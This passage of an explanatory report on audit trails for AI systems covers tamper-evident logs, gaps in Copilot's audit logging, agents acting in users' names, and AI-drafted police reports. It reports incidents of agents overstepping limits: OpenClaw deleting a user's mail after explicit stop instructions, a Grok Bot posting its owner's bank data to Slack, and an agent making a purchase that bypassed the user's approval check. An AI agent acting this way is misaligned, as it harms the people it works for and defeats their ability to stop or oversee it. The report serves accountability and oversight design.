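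They leave out the model's reasoning because the text varies between models and versions, and because some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

### Capture, store and use

Ojewale and colleagues divide the work of keeping a trail into three layers, which they call capture, store and use.

In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters write an entry whenever something relevant happens, such as a new version going live. People have to supply the approvals and waivers, and the paper's demonstration software provides a form asking for the owner, reason, scope and any conditions. For example, the head of repairs might approve the classifier on condition that staff check a sample of the routine pile every week.

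The store layer keeps all of these entries in one sequence that the software may add to but not rewrite. The association will not have the provider's account of how it trained version 4.2 or why it replaced 4.1, which the provider may regard as a trade secret. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the provider publish a signed reference to its own entry, with the version number and a hash of the model. An auditor could then confirm, without seeing the provider's files, that both organisations' records concern the same model. This requires the provider to cooperate, and a small landlord is in a weak position to insist.

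The use layer lets auditors check that nobody has altered the entries, pull out everything about one inbox between two dates, compare two versions, and export the relevant part. An organisation can also set rules, such as no release without prior approval, and a search for violations would find version 4.2.

The authors present their software as a proof of concept and illustrate its use only with the bank and a similar hospital case. They leave to future research how auditors would work with such a trail and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour. They also point out that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. An entry for the version change in February, followed by a missed leak in March, would give the association reason to suspect the change, but the association would still have to run both versions on the message to find out whether the change was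 responsible.

### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

Suppose the tenant's ceiling comes down, and somebody at the association opens the log and changes "routine" to "urgent". In an ordinary database nothing need show. A hash chain makes the change visible as follows:

1. The program writes the first entry, adds a fixed starting value, and computes a hash from the two together.
2. It copies that hash into the second entry and computes a new hash from everything in the second entry, including the copied hash.
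3. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on all the entries before it.

In symbols, if *H* is the hash function and *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n*, then *h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If a forger changes a word in entry 18,204, the entry's hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 18,205. The forger can correct that copy, but doing so changes the hash of 18,205, which then no longer matches the copy in 18,206. To hide the edit, the forger has to rewrite every later entry.

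Anyone who controls the storage can easily rewrite them all. At the 22 microseconds per entry that Nakrani measured for AuditWeave, redoing a year of the association's log, about 480,000 entries, would take around eleven seconds. Nakrani acknowledges this gap. The remedy is *anchoring*, which means regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside, for example by emailing it to the external auditor every night. A forger can still rewrite entries made since the last email, but if they change anything older, the log will no longer match the auditor's copy of the hash.

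The end of the chain is also weak, because no later entry contains a hash of the last one. Somebody who deletes the final fifty entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Without a later hash or an entry count from another source, replaying the chain cannot confirm that nobody has truncated the trail, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does.

A chain is also awkward for checking a single entry, because the auditor has to work through a long run of others. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. A million entries take 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of hashes and 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. To check the tenant's entry, the auditor hashes it, combines the result with the neighbouring hash from each round in turn, and compares the final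 hash with the root. The 20 neighbouring hashes take up 640 bytes. An ombudsman could check her entry this way without receiving any other tenant's messages.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer adds. They tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two, and recorded how often their software noticed:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With outside anchor |
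|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one case in ten, the one involving the last entry. Someone who keeps two versions of a log can show one history to the auditor and another to the court. Each version is consistent on its own, so only a comparison with an outside anchor reveals the fraud.

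Nakrani made 2,000 random changes to AuditWeave logs, and his software detected all of them. It checked a log of 100,000 entries in 1.21 seconds. The high detection rates in both projects follow from the mathematics, as Nakrani says of his own, so the tests mainly show that the programmers made no mistakes. Neither project included a test on a real dispute.

The Agent Flight Recorder needs little time, storage or money. Each entry takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log, so the association's 40,000 entries a month would fill about 20 megabytes. The system anchors the log on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The paper puts the price at $2.30 per 100,000 entries, or less than a dollar a month here. For internal audits, according to the paper, a hash chain on storage that permits no overwriting is enough. A housing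 association would rarely need more than that and the nightly email.

### Events that never reach the log

These measures protect only entries that have been written. If the software never logs an event, the next entry takes the next number and copies the previous entry's hash, so the chain still verifies. Similarly, page numbers in a notebook can show that a page was torn out, but not that someone failed to write something down.

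A log is complete if it records every event it should, and none of the three projects guarantees this. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal, and an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no entry. Nakrani assumes that the software records events faithfully. Ojewale and colleagues claim only that a verified timeline includes everything in the stored log.

An incomplete log can do more damage than no log. Suppose the email program records a label when a thread first arrives, but not when the classifier rechecks the thread after a new message. The log would contain one entry for the tenant's thread, "routine", which was correct on the day she first asked about parking. An auditor who trusted the log would conclude that the classifier had never processed the message about the leak, and that the officer must have overlooked it. With no log, the auditor would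 at least have known that the cause was uncertain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think special hardware could reduce the problem. A protected processor can prove to an outsider that it is running an unmodified copy of a published program, so an auditor could check that the recording software was in place and intact. They have not built this, and they expect some ways around it to remain.

### The Copilot audit-log flaw

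Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. When a user asks it to summarise a file, Microsoft's audit log should record the interaction and name the file. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that the log sometimes left the file out. He found he could cause the omission on demand by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it.

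In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman describes the result as an empty log. According to heise's *AI assistant* and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, there was an entry, but it did not identify the file. The difference is slight for an investigator, because in either case an employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents through Copilot, and searching the log for those documents would not have turned up the employee's name.

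Korman found the gap by accident. He was trying to trigger log entries to test a product and noticed that they were unreliable, so he concluded that the gap could also arise by chance in ordinary use. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had already described the problem in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Microsoft had not fixed it.

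Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft's security response centre. On 7 July its status page listed the report as "reproducing", the stage at which engineers try to recreate a problem. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, though Microsoft had not told him of any fix. On 2 August Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish on 18 August.

Korman then asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, which identifies a security flaw in a public catalogue that many organisations use to track their risks. Microsoft replied that it issues these numbers when customers have to act to protect themselves, whereas this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman pointed out that this was not Microsoft's published policy. heise notes that about a year earlier the company had promised CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not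 need to act. Microsoft then gave another reason, that it had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical" and so below the threshold. Korman accepts that this fits the policy but disagrees with the policy. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him that it did not plan to notify customers.

Microsoft's first reason makes sense for most flaws, because customers have nothing to install once the company has repaired its own servers. But repairing a flaw in a log does not restore the file names missing from earlier months. Customers needed to know about the flaw so they could stop treating the logs from those months as complete and tell anyone who had relied on them.

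Most of the detail about Microsoft's conduct comes from Korman, who had a grievance by the end. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* cites only his article and hedges its summary with "reportedly" and "allegedly". The technical claim has better support because Bargury had independently found the same thing. A test described on Tony Redmond's site, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, repeated Korman's request after the fix, and the log contained the file details, as it should.

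It is unknown how much harm the flaw did. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists it as an incident but notes that no specific harm had come to light. Korman argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August may have an incomplete log, but he does not estimate how often the gap occurred. Customers would struggle to estimate this themselves, because a Copilot answer that used no files presumably left an entry similar to an incomplete one.

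### A second gap, and what Microsoft logs now

A few weeks later, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found another gap, in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes their test. They created an agent, changed its settings, shared and published it, waited 24 hours for slow entries to arrive, and compared the log with Microsoft's list of recorded events. Four kinds of event were missing, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off a separate log of its conversations. An intruder could therefore have opened an agent to the public and turned off the record of what it disclosed without either change appearing in the audit log.

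Microsoft rated this flaw "important" too, and by October all four events were appearing. In November two had stopped again. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers reported that they could not reproduce the fault, while Datadog still saw those events only occasionally. Datadog sells products that watch such logs, so it profits from concern about them, but it published its steps, and anyone with an account can repeat them. The episode also shows that a log can become incomplete again after a successful repair, so an organisation needs to keep checking it.

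Both gaps concerned events that Microsoft had promised to record. In March 2025, months before the Copilot fix, Microsoft stated in its documentation that audit records include references to the files Copilot accessed. Korman and Datadog found the gaps by performing actions themselves and then checking the log for the corresponding entries. More systematic tests for missing entries use the same method.

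According to Microsoft's current documentation, the record of a Copilot interaction includes the user, the time, the program used, and the name and version of the model. For each file or message that Copilot used, the record gives an identifier, any confidentiality label, whether Copilot read, created or changed the item, and whether the attempt succeeded. The record also flags signs of hidden instructions in a file. Administrators' changes to Copilot's settings have separate entries.

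The documented fields do not include the text of the output or any approval with its reasons, both of which belong in the housing association's ideal entry. The audit record identifies the prompt and the answer only by message number. The log is also designed mainly around interactions between a user and Copilot. If an officer asks Copilot in Outlook to summarise the tenant's thread, the log should record it. But a classifier that labels mail as it arrives involves no prompt, and the association cannot be sure from the list of Copilot events that such a label would be logged.

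### The case against logging everything

The obvious answer to missing entries is to record more, and there are good reasons to hesitate.

One is the privacy of staff, because some of the most valuable entries are also the most intrusive. Ojewale and colleagues invent a second case, about an AI tool that drafts doctors' notes, in which they want investigators to see how often doctors accepted drafts almost unchanged. That would help show whether doctors rely on the tool too much, but it would also let a manager rank doctors by how carefully they read. Ojewale and colleagues warn that having logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers. Staff who expect surveillance may instead paste letters into a private chatbot, where the association has no log.

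Microsoft 365 for IT Pros reports another objection, from the law firm Redgrave, which warns that if records show Copilot opening certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as potentially relevant. Copilot may open a file only briefly while searching for an answer, so the log can widen a dispute to documents that no person read. This is a real drawback for the association. But the same entries may be the tenant's only evidence that the program had her message about the leak, so a landlord's wish to avoid legal exposure is a poor reason to keep no record.

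Storage costs little, but logging can still be expensive. Microsoft charges per record to log other companies' AI applications and leaves that logging off until a customer turns on billing. An association that uses a third-party email classifier might therefore have to pay extra for the log it most needs.

A log can be useful even if nobody reads all of it. At five seconds per entry, the association's 40,000 monthly entries would take a person more than 55 hours to read, but an investigator with a complaint needs only a few of them, provided the log is easy to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an artificial log and looked for the safety check that had dealt with it. A plain text search returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only the right one. They chose the questions themselves and compared their system with a very basic log,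 so a mature product would do better than 1 in 79.

A more serious drawback of unread logs is that gaps in them persist. The Copilot flaw remained for at least eleven months after Bargury's talk, in a log that many organisations relied on.

### Restricting access, keeping less and hashing the content

An organisation can reduce these problems without giving up the trail, though every way of doing so loses something.

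An audit system can separate permission to see that an event happened from permission to read its content. Microsoft's tools work roughly this way. An investigator may see the user, the time and the files but no prompt. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) explains that either the system never captured the text or the investigator lacks permission to read it. Separate permissions protect staff and tenants from casual browsing, but they slow down inquiries and make it harder to tell withheld text from missing text.

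Restricted access works better if someone can check who has been looking. *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* (Redmond, 2026) describes two new Microsoft audit events that record who opens Purview, the set of tools that contains the audit log. Somebody still has to review those entries, and a small association may have only one administrator, who would be checking their own access.

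It can also delete entries sooner. According to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with a more expensive licence. Short retention limits surveillance and exposure in court, but complaints take a long time. If the program labelled the tenant's message on 3 March, a 180-day log would lose the entry on 30 August, quite possibly before an ombudsman had opened the case. On the same 180-day setting, the last records affected by the Copilot flaw expired in mid-February 2026, so customers who heard of the flaw after that had none left to examine.

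Redmond (2026) reports in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* that Microsoft is separating the retention rules for Copilot interactions from those for Teams, its chat and meeting program. An organisation can then keep records of one for longer than the other.

Hashing the content is the most elegant option but also the easiest to get wrong. Once the association deletes the tenant's message, the hash in the log proves only that some text existed. Hashes also give little protection to short or predictable content. The hash of "routine" is always the same, so anyone can hash "routine" and "urgent" and see which one matches the log. Hashing every name on a list of tenants is hardly more difficult. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but then an auditor needs the key to check the hash.

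Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt the content and store it separately from the chain, with a different key for each entry. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. To erase content, the organisation destroys the key material and leaves the chain intact, whereas deleting a whole entry would break it. The software derives the entry keys in each batch from a single batch key, so the organisation must destroy or replace that key too. The arrangement also depends on the auditor's restraint, and a court that obtains the batch key can read the whole batch.

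The housing association could reasonably keep the approvals, model versions and settings for years, because they contain little about any tenant or officer and take up almost no space. The messages, drafts and prompts carry most of the privacy risk, so it could delete them after a fixed period, as long as that period is longer than its complaints usually take and it pauses deletion for any thread under complaint.

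## Actions taken in a user's name in email and messaging

Software often sends email from a person's own account, and the log may then list only that person as the sender. This makes email harder to trace than a label, whose log entry can include the classifier that assigned it. Sending a message this way is a *delegated action*, one that software takes with a user's permissions and in the user's name. Reading a file, deleting a message and posting in a chat channel can also be delegated actions.

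### One consent, many actions

Many email services let other software act for a user through a standard called OAuth. If the housing association's repairs officer connects an AI assistant to a work mailbox, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The assistant sends the officer to the email service's own sign-in page, which lists the permissions the assistant needs, such as reading and sending mail.
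2. The officer signs in and clicks "Allow". The assistant never receives the password.
3. The email service issues an *access token*, a string of characters tied to the officer's account, the assistant and the permissions on the list.
4. The assistant attaches the token to each later request, and the service carries out the request with the officer's permissions.

Access tokens often expire within hours, but the assistant can usually get new ones without asking again, so one click in January may authorise an email in March. Administrators can also consent for a whole organisation, and then the officer may never see the list.

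The token usually identifies the calling program, so the service could log both the officer and the assistant, though not every log does. Agents that work through the user's own logins make this harder. Grok Bot, a set of always-on agents that SpaceXAI introduced in August 2026, can log into workplace programs and keep working on a cloud computer, according to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026). eesel, which has a competing product, reports in *Grok Bot explained* that all of a user's bots share one computer and one set of logins, and that a view for auditing their actions is still to come. When a bot logs into a program this way, the program may have little information to distinguish the bot from its owner.

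Some people give an agent their password. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* reports that the bank has asked customers not to do this. A password has no list of permissions and no expiry date, so the agent can do nearly everything the customer can.

A single request can set off many actions because agents break a task into steps, often without showing them to the user (Mint, *Personal AI agents are great*). In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), the former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat warns that a system that is 95% accurate on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors are independent, such a system gets all 20 steps right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

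### The same email in three logs

Suppose the officer sees the summary "permit query" on the morning of 3 March and tells the assistant to answer the parking queries. At 10:47 the assistant emails the tenant from the officer's account to explain how permits work. The email doesn't mention the leak. The association could log it under the officer's identity, under a separate identity for the assistant, or under both with a link to the instruction:

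| | Officer only | Assistant only | Both, with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Repairs officer sent email | Mail assistant sent email | Mail assistant sent email for repairs officer, following instruction 311 |
| Did software send it? | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| For whom? | The officer, apparently | Unknown | The officer |
| What did the officer ask for? | Unknown | Unknown | "Answer the parking queries" |
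| Did the officer want this email? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but the instruction is evidence |

If the log names only the officer, an investigator could reasonably conclude that the officer read a report of a leak next to a light fitting and replied about parking. The officer could then face a disciplinary hearing over an email they never saw. Naming only the assistant avoids this mistake, but if thirty colleagues share the assistant, nobody can tell whose request it was carrying out.

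The linked entry uses the "on behalf of" relation from W3C's provenance model and adds the request. OAuth can support this entry because a 2020 extension lets a token name both the user and the software acting for them. The link should lead to the officer's own words, because a mistake in the assistant's paraphrase would look like the officer's mistake.

### Permission, instruction and intention

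Investigators of a delegated action need to separate three questions:

- **Permission:** was the software allowed to reach this item or take this action?
- **Instruction:** did somebody ask it to?
- **Intention:** did the user want this result?

The assistant had permission to email the tenant, and the officer had told it to answer parking queries. But the officer didn't intend it to send a paragraph about permits to a tenant who had water coming through her ceiling. Software can check permissions automatically and save instructions word for word, but it can't record what the user intended. The closest substitute is the user's approval of the exact message before it goes out.

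In early 2026 a bug let Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat feature summarise emails in the Drafts and Sent Items folders that users had labelled confidential, although their organisations had set rules to keep Copilot away from such mail. This bug was separate from the 2025 flaw in Copilot's audit log. Fox News dates it from 21 January, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* gives that as the day the bug was first identified, so it may have started earlier. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and has not disclosed how many organisations the bug affected.

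Microsoft told Fox News that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". If that is right, the damage was limited. A manager who asked Copilot about an eviction might have got a summary of their own confidential draft, but nobody else would have seen it. Slack similarly says that its assistant, Slackbot, shows only what the user can already access.

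The reply addresses the user's permission to read the emails but not Copilot's permission to process them. The organisations had set separate limits on what an employee could read and what software could process for that employee, and Copilot violated the second. Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded this content, but maintained that its data protection policies "remained intact". That is hard to reconcile with its own service notice, quoted by Windows Central, which describes Copilot summarising labelled emails despite a policy against it.

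Shane Mac, chief executive of XMTP Labs, had two Grok Bots. He gave one, "Personal CFO", read-only access to his bank accounts, and connected the other, "Chief of Staff", to his company's Slack, a workplace chat program. Mint reports that in autumn 2026 an employee alerted him to a Slack post showing his account balances, the costs of a house project and his car insurance payments. The post appeared under Mac's own name and other executives could see it for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, which relays a report from the German site t3n.

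The finance bot had no access to Slack, but it could exchange messages with the other bot, which could post there. Mac believed he had made it impossible for his bots to read his bank data and post it at work. Read-only access protected his money, but it did not stop the bots from sharing what they read. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to the bots' shared cloud computer.

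The instruction the bots were following is less clear. Heute reports that Mac wanted a monthly summary sent only to him and complained that nobody had prompted the post. In a follow-up that Mint quotes, he wrote that the agent "handled an ambiguous instruction badly" and had mixed up chat groups with similar names. Both accounts could be true if he asked for the summary but not for that audience. The bot apologized ("Wrong audience for personal cash"), but only a record of Mac's instruction and of the messages between the bots could settle what they were told to do.

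Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent whose website advertises that it "Clears your inbox" (Fortune, 2026). She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". On 23 February 2026 she posted that it had begun deleting her mail anyway. Willison (2026) describes screenshots of her sending "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while the agent kept deleting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

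Yue says the size of her inbox triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter version so that the model can continue, and that the shorter version left out her instruction. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Nearly everything known about the incident, including the account in Krebs on Security (2026), comes from her posts, though she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her. The reports also differ on the scale. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of emails, while Goldman reports the entire inbox.

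OpenClaw had permission to delete the mail, but its user had explicitly told it not to. A log that kept only the compacted conversation would make it look as though she had never given that instruction. The association should therefore save each instruction outside the model's working text, so that compaction cannot remove it.

### Ways to limit what an agent can do

Several design measures could have changed these outcomes, at some cost in convenience:

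| Measure | Mainly protects | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for the agent | Permission, and the record of instructions | Another account to manage, and folders to share with it |
| Narrow, expiring permissions | Permission | More consent requests, and jobs that stop when access expires |
| Drafts instead of sending | Intention | Somebody has to read and send each message |
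| Delayed sending | Intention | Every message arrives later |
| Undo | Intention, after the event | Deleted material stays in storage |

A separate identity lets an administrator give the assistant less access than the officer has. For example, the assistant could open the parking folder but not messages about evictions. In Mac's case, a separate identity would not have prevented the post, but colleagues would have known at once that a bot had written it. The log would still need a link to the instruction, or it would have the same gaps as the "assistant only" entry.

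Narrow permissions would have helped Yue most. If OpenClaw had been able to read her mail but not delete it, losing her instruction would have done little harm. Important prohibitions belong in the permission settings, because the email service enforces those regardless of what text is in the model's context. The Slack leak complicates this because agents that can pass data to one another effectively have all of each other's permissions, so somebody has to check the combined permissions. Expiry dates limit how long a forgotten consent remains dangerous, but if staff see a consent page every morning, they will probably click "Allow" without reading it.

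Drafting suits messages that depend on judgement. The consultant Breeanna Whitehead told Goldman about a client who wanted to automate emails to investors. The AI wrote them well but couldn't tell when an investor was losing interest, so a person had to decide whether to send each one. Reviewing drafts takes a lot of time when there are many messages. If the association's assistant drafted replies to all 9,500 routine messages a month and staff spent 20 seconds on each, they would need about 53 hours. Staff can also approve a wrong draft because it looks fine. The officer who believes the tenant is asking about a permit will approve a polite answer about permits, unless the program shows the tenant's latest message beside the draft.

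The agent must not be able to complete or avoid the approval step. Good Morning America reports that after a coding agent deleted his company's data, a chief executive named Crane proposed that the person should have to type the name of the thing to be deleted or confirm by text message. The data was later recovered. Mint interviewed the communications professional Annica Benning, whose agent sent her an approval link before it charged her credit card. She needed the check to cover all purchases, but it covered only credit card charges, so the agent bought her a bikini without approval from a shop that took store credit.

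Delayed sending gives the user time to notice a mistake. Gmail lets people cancel a message for up to 30 seconds, which is enough for someone who spots a typo right after sending but doesn't help if an agent sends mail overnight. A delay of several hours would help with overnight messages but would be much too long for an urgent reply, such as one about a burst pipe. The user also needs a stop control that works from anywhere. A reply to Yue quoted by PC Gamer claimed that the single word "stop" would have halted OpenClaw. If so, the control needs redesigning so that it still works when a panicking user adds "don't do anything".

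Actions are easiest to undo inside the organisation's own systems. Moving a thread out of "Parking" is easy, and so is restoring a deleted message if the program keeps it in a bin for a month. The agent's commands in Yue's screenshots refer to putting emails in the trash, so she may have been able to recover them. Once an action reaches other people, undoing it depends on them. Benning's agent also booked a dinner for an evening when she had other plans, and she avoided a no-show fee of $50 a head only because the restaurant agreed to waive it. Mac could have the Slack post deleted, but his colleagues had already had two hours to read it.

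These incidents suggest where each measure would have taken effect, but not how many errors it would prevent in ordinary use. Narrow permissions look like the best starting point for the association because they add no work for staff on each message. Drafts and delays are worth the trouble mainly for messages sent outside the association, and deciding which of those need approval is a separate problem.

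### Should the user simply answer for the tool?

A simpler approach would hold users responsible for whatever their tools do. Someone who lends out a signature stamp is responsible for the letters signed with it, and so has a reason to lend it carefully. Users also know best what result they wanted. TechRadar takes a similar view of payments. It says the onus is largely on the customer if an agent buys something they didn't want, because the agent couldn't have paid without their bank details.

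Yue more or less agrees. She called it a "rookie mistake", PC Gamer reports, and admitted that weeks of success on a test inbox had made her overconfident. She had chosen the agent, connected it and decided when to use it on real mail, so it seems fair that she answer for the result.

The argument is weaker for Mac, who had tried to keep his two bots apart. It fails for the confidential emails, where users had applied the labels and administrators had set the rules. The fault was in Microsoft's code, and holding the users responsible would not have improved it.

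A feature switched on by default is a harder case, because the user may never have decided to use it. Seaman (2026), in *How We Rebuilt Slackbot*, presents this as an advantage, promising "nothing to install, learn, or manage". Employers also make the choice for their staff. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, describes one such rollout, which followed a trial in which staff reportedly saved 43 minutes a day. Savings on that scale are a good reason for an employer to adopt a tool, but the staff still haven't made the decision themselves.

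Suppose an update makes the association's email program answer routine messages under the officer's name by default. The officer has given no instruction and seen no consent page, and may learn of the feature only when a tenant complains. Blaming the officer would not make anyone more careful, because the officer was never given a decision to make. The provider chose the default, and the association's administrator could have changed it.

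Software with automatic settings can send messages that nobody would have sent by hand. OODA Loop's *AI assistants are blabbing our embarrassing work secrets* (2024) describes how the transcription service Otter.ai automatically emailed the engineer Alex Bilzerian a transcript of his meeting with investors. The transcript included what the investors said after he left about their firm's failures and doctored figures, and he called off the deal. If the investors had switched on automatic transcripts themselves, it would be fair to hold them responsible for not checking who would receive them, but more of the responsibility would lie with the provider if the setting was on by default.

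One argument for holding users responsible is that staff accept a feature if they know about it and keep using it. This is reasonable when an officer reads a draft and sends it, but less so for automatic replies that only an administrator can switch off. Whatever the association decides about its staff, it should still answer to the tenant for a message sent in its name.

Providers can also accept responsibility themselves. When an X user was considering connecting Grok Bot to a bank account in August 2026, Elon Musk replied, "If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise* (2026). A post to one user is a much weaker commitment than a contract with all users. Compensation would also do little for Mac, who lost privacy rather than money.

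## Records that people and AI write together

If the association has to answer to the tenant for a message sent in its name, it may need to produce that message years later. A document kept for such purposes is a *record*, which ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, defines as information that a person or organisation creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. The officer's half-finished reply to the tenant is only a document, but the version the officer sends is a record because it shows what the association told her. A false statement can also be a record, since it is evidence of what its author claimed.

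The standard lists four qualities that an organisation needs in its records, and AI features can weaken each of them:

| Quality | Meaning | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The record really comes from the person and the time it gives | An officer signs sentences that a model wrote |
| Reliability | The contents are a full and accurate account of the facts | A transcript mishears a word, or a draft adds a detail |
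| Integrity | The record is complete and unaltered | The program replaces an old summary with a new one |
| Usability | People can find, open and interpret the record | The program files a leak under "Parking" |

Integrity is the easiest to protect because a hash can reveal changes made to a report after an officer signs it, though not whether the report was right when it was signed. AI drafting and transcription mostly threaten authenticity and reliability, and people have argued about this most over police reports.

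### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that it shapes decisions on probable cause and pretrial detention, and later plea bargains and trial strategy. In April 2024 Axon, the company that makes Tasers and many American police body cameras, launched Draft One, which writes the first version of such reports. It works roughly like this:

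1. The officer stops recording, and Axon's software uploads the audio and transcribes it.
2. A variant of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative, with bracketed placeholders where information is missing.
3. The officer edits the draft, fills in or removes the placeholders, and types their name under a statement that the report is accurate.
4. The officer pastes the text into the police agency's records system or submits it in Axon's own.

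Draft One does not analyse the video, so if an officer sees a knife but never mentions it aloud, the draft leaves it out. It also picks up speech unrelated to the incident. Tangermann's *Cops Forced to Explain Why AI Generated Police Report Claimed Officer Transformed* describes a report in Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background.

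A plausible error is more worrying than an absurd one, such as a report about a frog, because the person signing the report is less likely to notice it. When Australian police tested Draft One on a past case, the draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life, which a reader might expect in a report about a hidden gun. On the footage, she said there were no threats, according to Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*.

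### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation found

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One. The EFF used public-records requests to dozens of police agencies to collect reports, emails, procurement documents, policies and software settings. Its staff read these alongside Axon's manuals and marketing. They found that Draft One saved neither the AI's draft nor the edited versions, and that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

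If a finished police report said that a suspect "made a threatening gesture", nobody could later tell whether the officer saw the gesture or the model inferred it from the audio. An officer whose testimony contradicted the report could also blame the AI, as EFF pointed out in its review of the year, and there would be no record to disprove that claim.

Axon's audit log showed when an officer had requested a draft, signed the accuracy statement or changed a setting. But EFF found no way to export a list of all the reports written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not produce one. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could, because it puts a disclosure in every such report. Its staff searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon had better information than its customers. When the police in Frederick,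 Colorado, struggled with a similar request, the company exported the list from its internal tracking.

EFF opposes any police use of AI to write reports, and its claim that Axon deliberately avoided accountability is partly a judgement about motives. Its central finding is not in dispute, though. At a roundtable, Axon's product manager for generative AI said the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". By disclosure, he meant the duty to hand over material in legal proceedings. He also presented it as an advantage that there would be no extra copies. A colleague added that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either.

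EFF replied that a police report typed in a word processor has one author, the officer, while Draft One adds a second. This seems right, and it matters even when the officer is honest. Axon's standard statement has the officer confirm that the report accurately represents "my recollection". According to the US Justice Department's COPS Office, police who like these tools value them partly for capturing speech that the officer did not notice or does not remember hearing. Including that speech may well make the report more complete, but it is not part of the officer's recollection.

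Axon also argues that courts mostly use reports to refresh a testifying officer's memory, and that the footage remains available for checking. The footage is a good way to resolve doubts about accuracy, since anyone who can watch it can hear what the woman said about threats, but it doesn't show who wrote the sentence. And an officer who rereads a model's sentence a year later may form a new memory from it instead of refreshing an old one.

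Axon told Ars Technica, for the article *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that its safeguards for Draft One include human decisions at crucial points and openness about the tool's use. Those safeguards can show that an officer used Draft One, but not which words the tool generated.

### California's SB 524

California's governor signed a law on this, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports. The text is now in California's *Penal Code section 13663*. When police use AI to write all or part of an official report:

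- the report must name each AI program used and carry a sentence disclosing that AI wrote all or part of it
- the officer must sign to verify that the facts are true and correct
- the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report
- for the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage behind the report.

Utah already required a disclaimer and an accuracy check, but California went further by making agencies keep the draft. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, argued in a California State Senate press release that too often "police narratives become the default truth, even when they contain errors or biases". Police chiefs and the state's main police officers' association opposed it, mainly because of the administrative burden.

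The law also provides that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This addresses the reasonable worry that, if drafts are kept, a defence lawyer could read out a sentence the officer had deleted and present it as the officer's earlier account.

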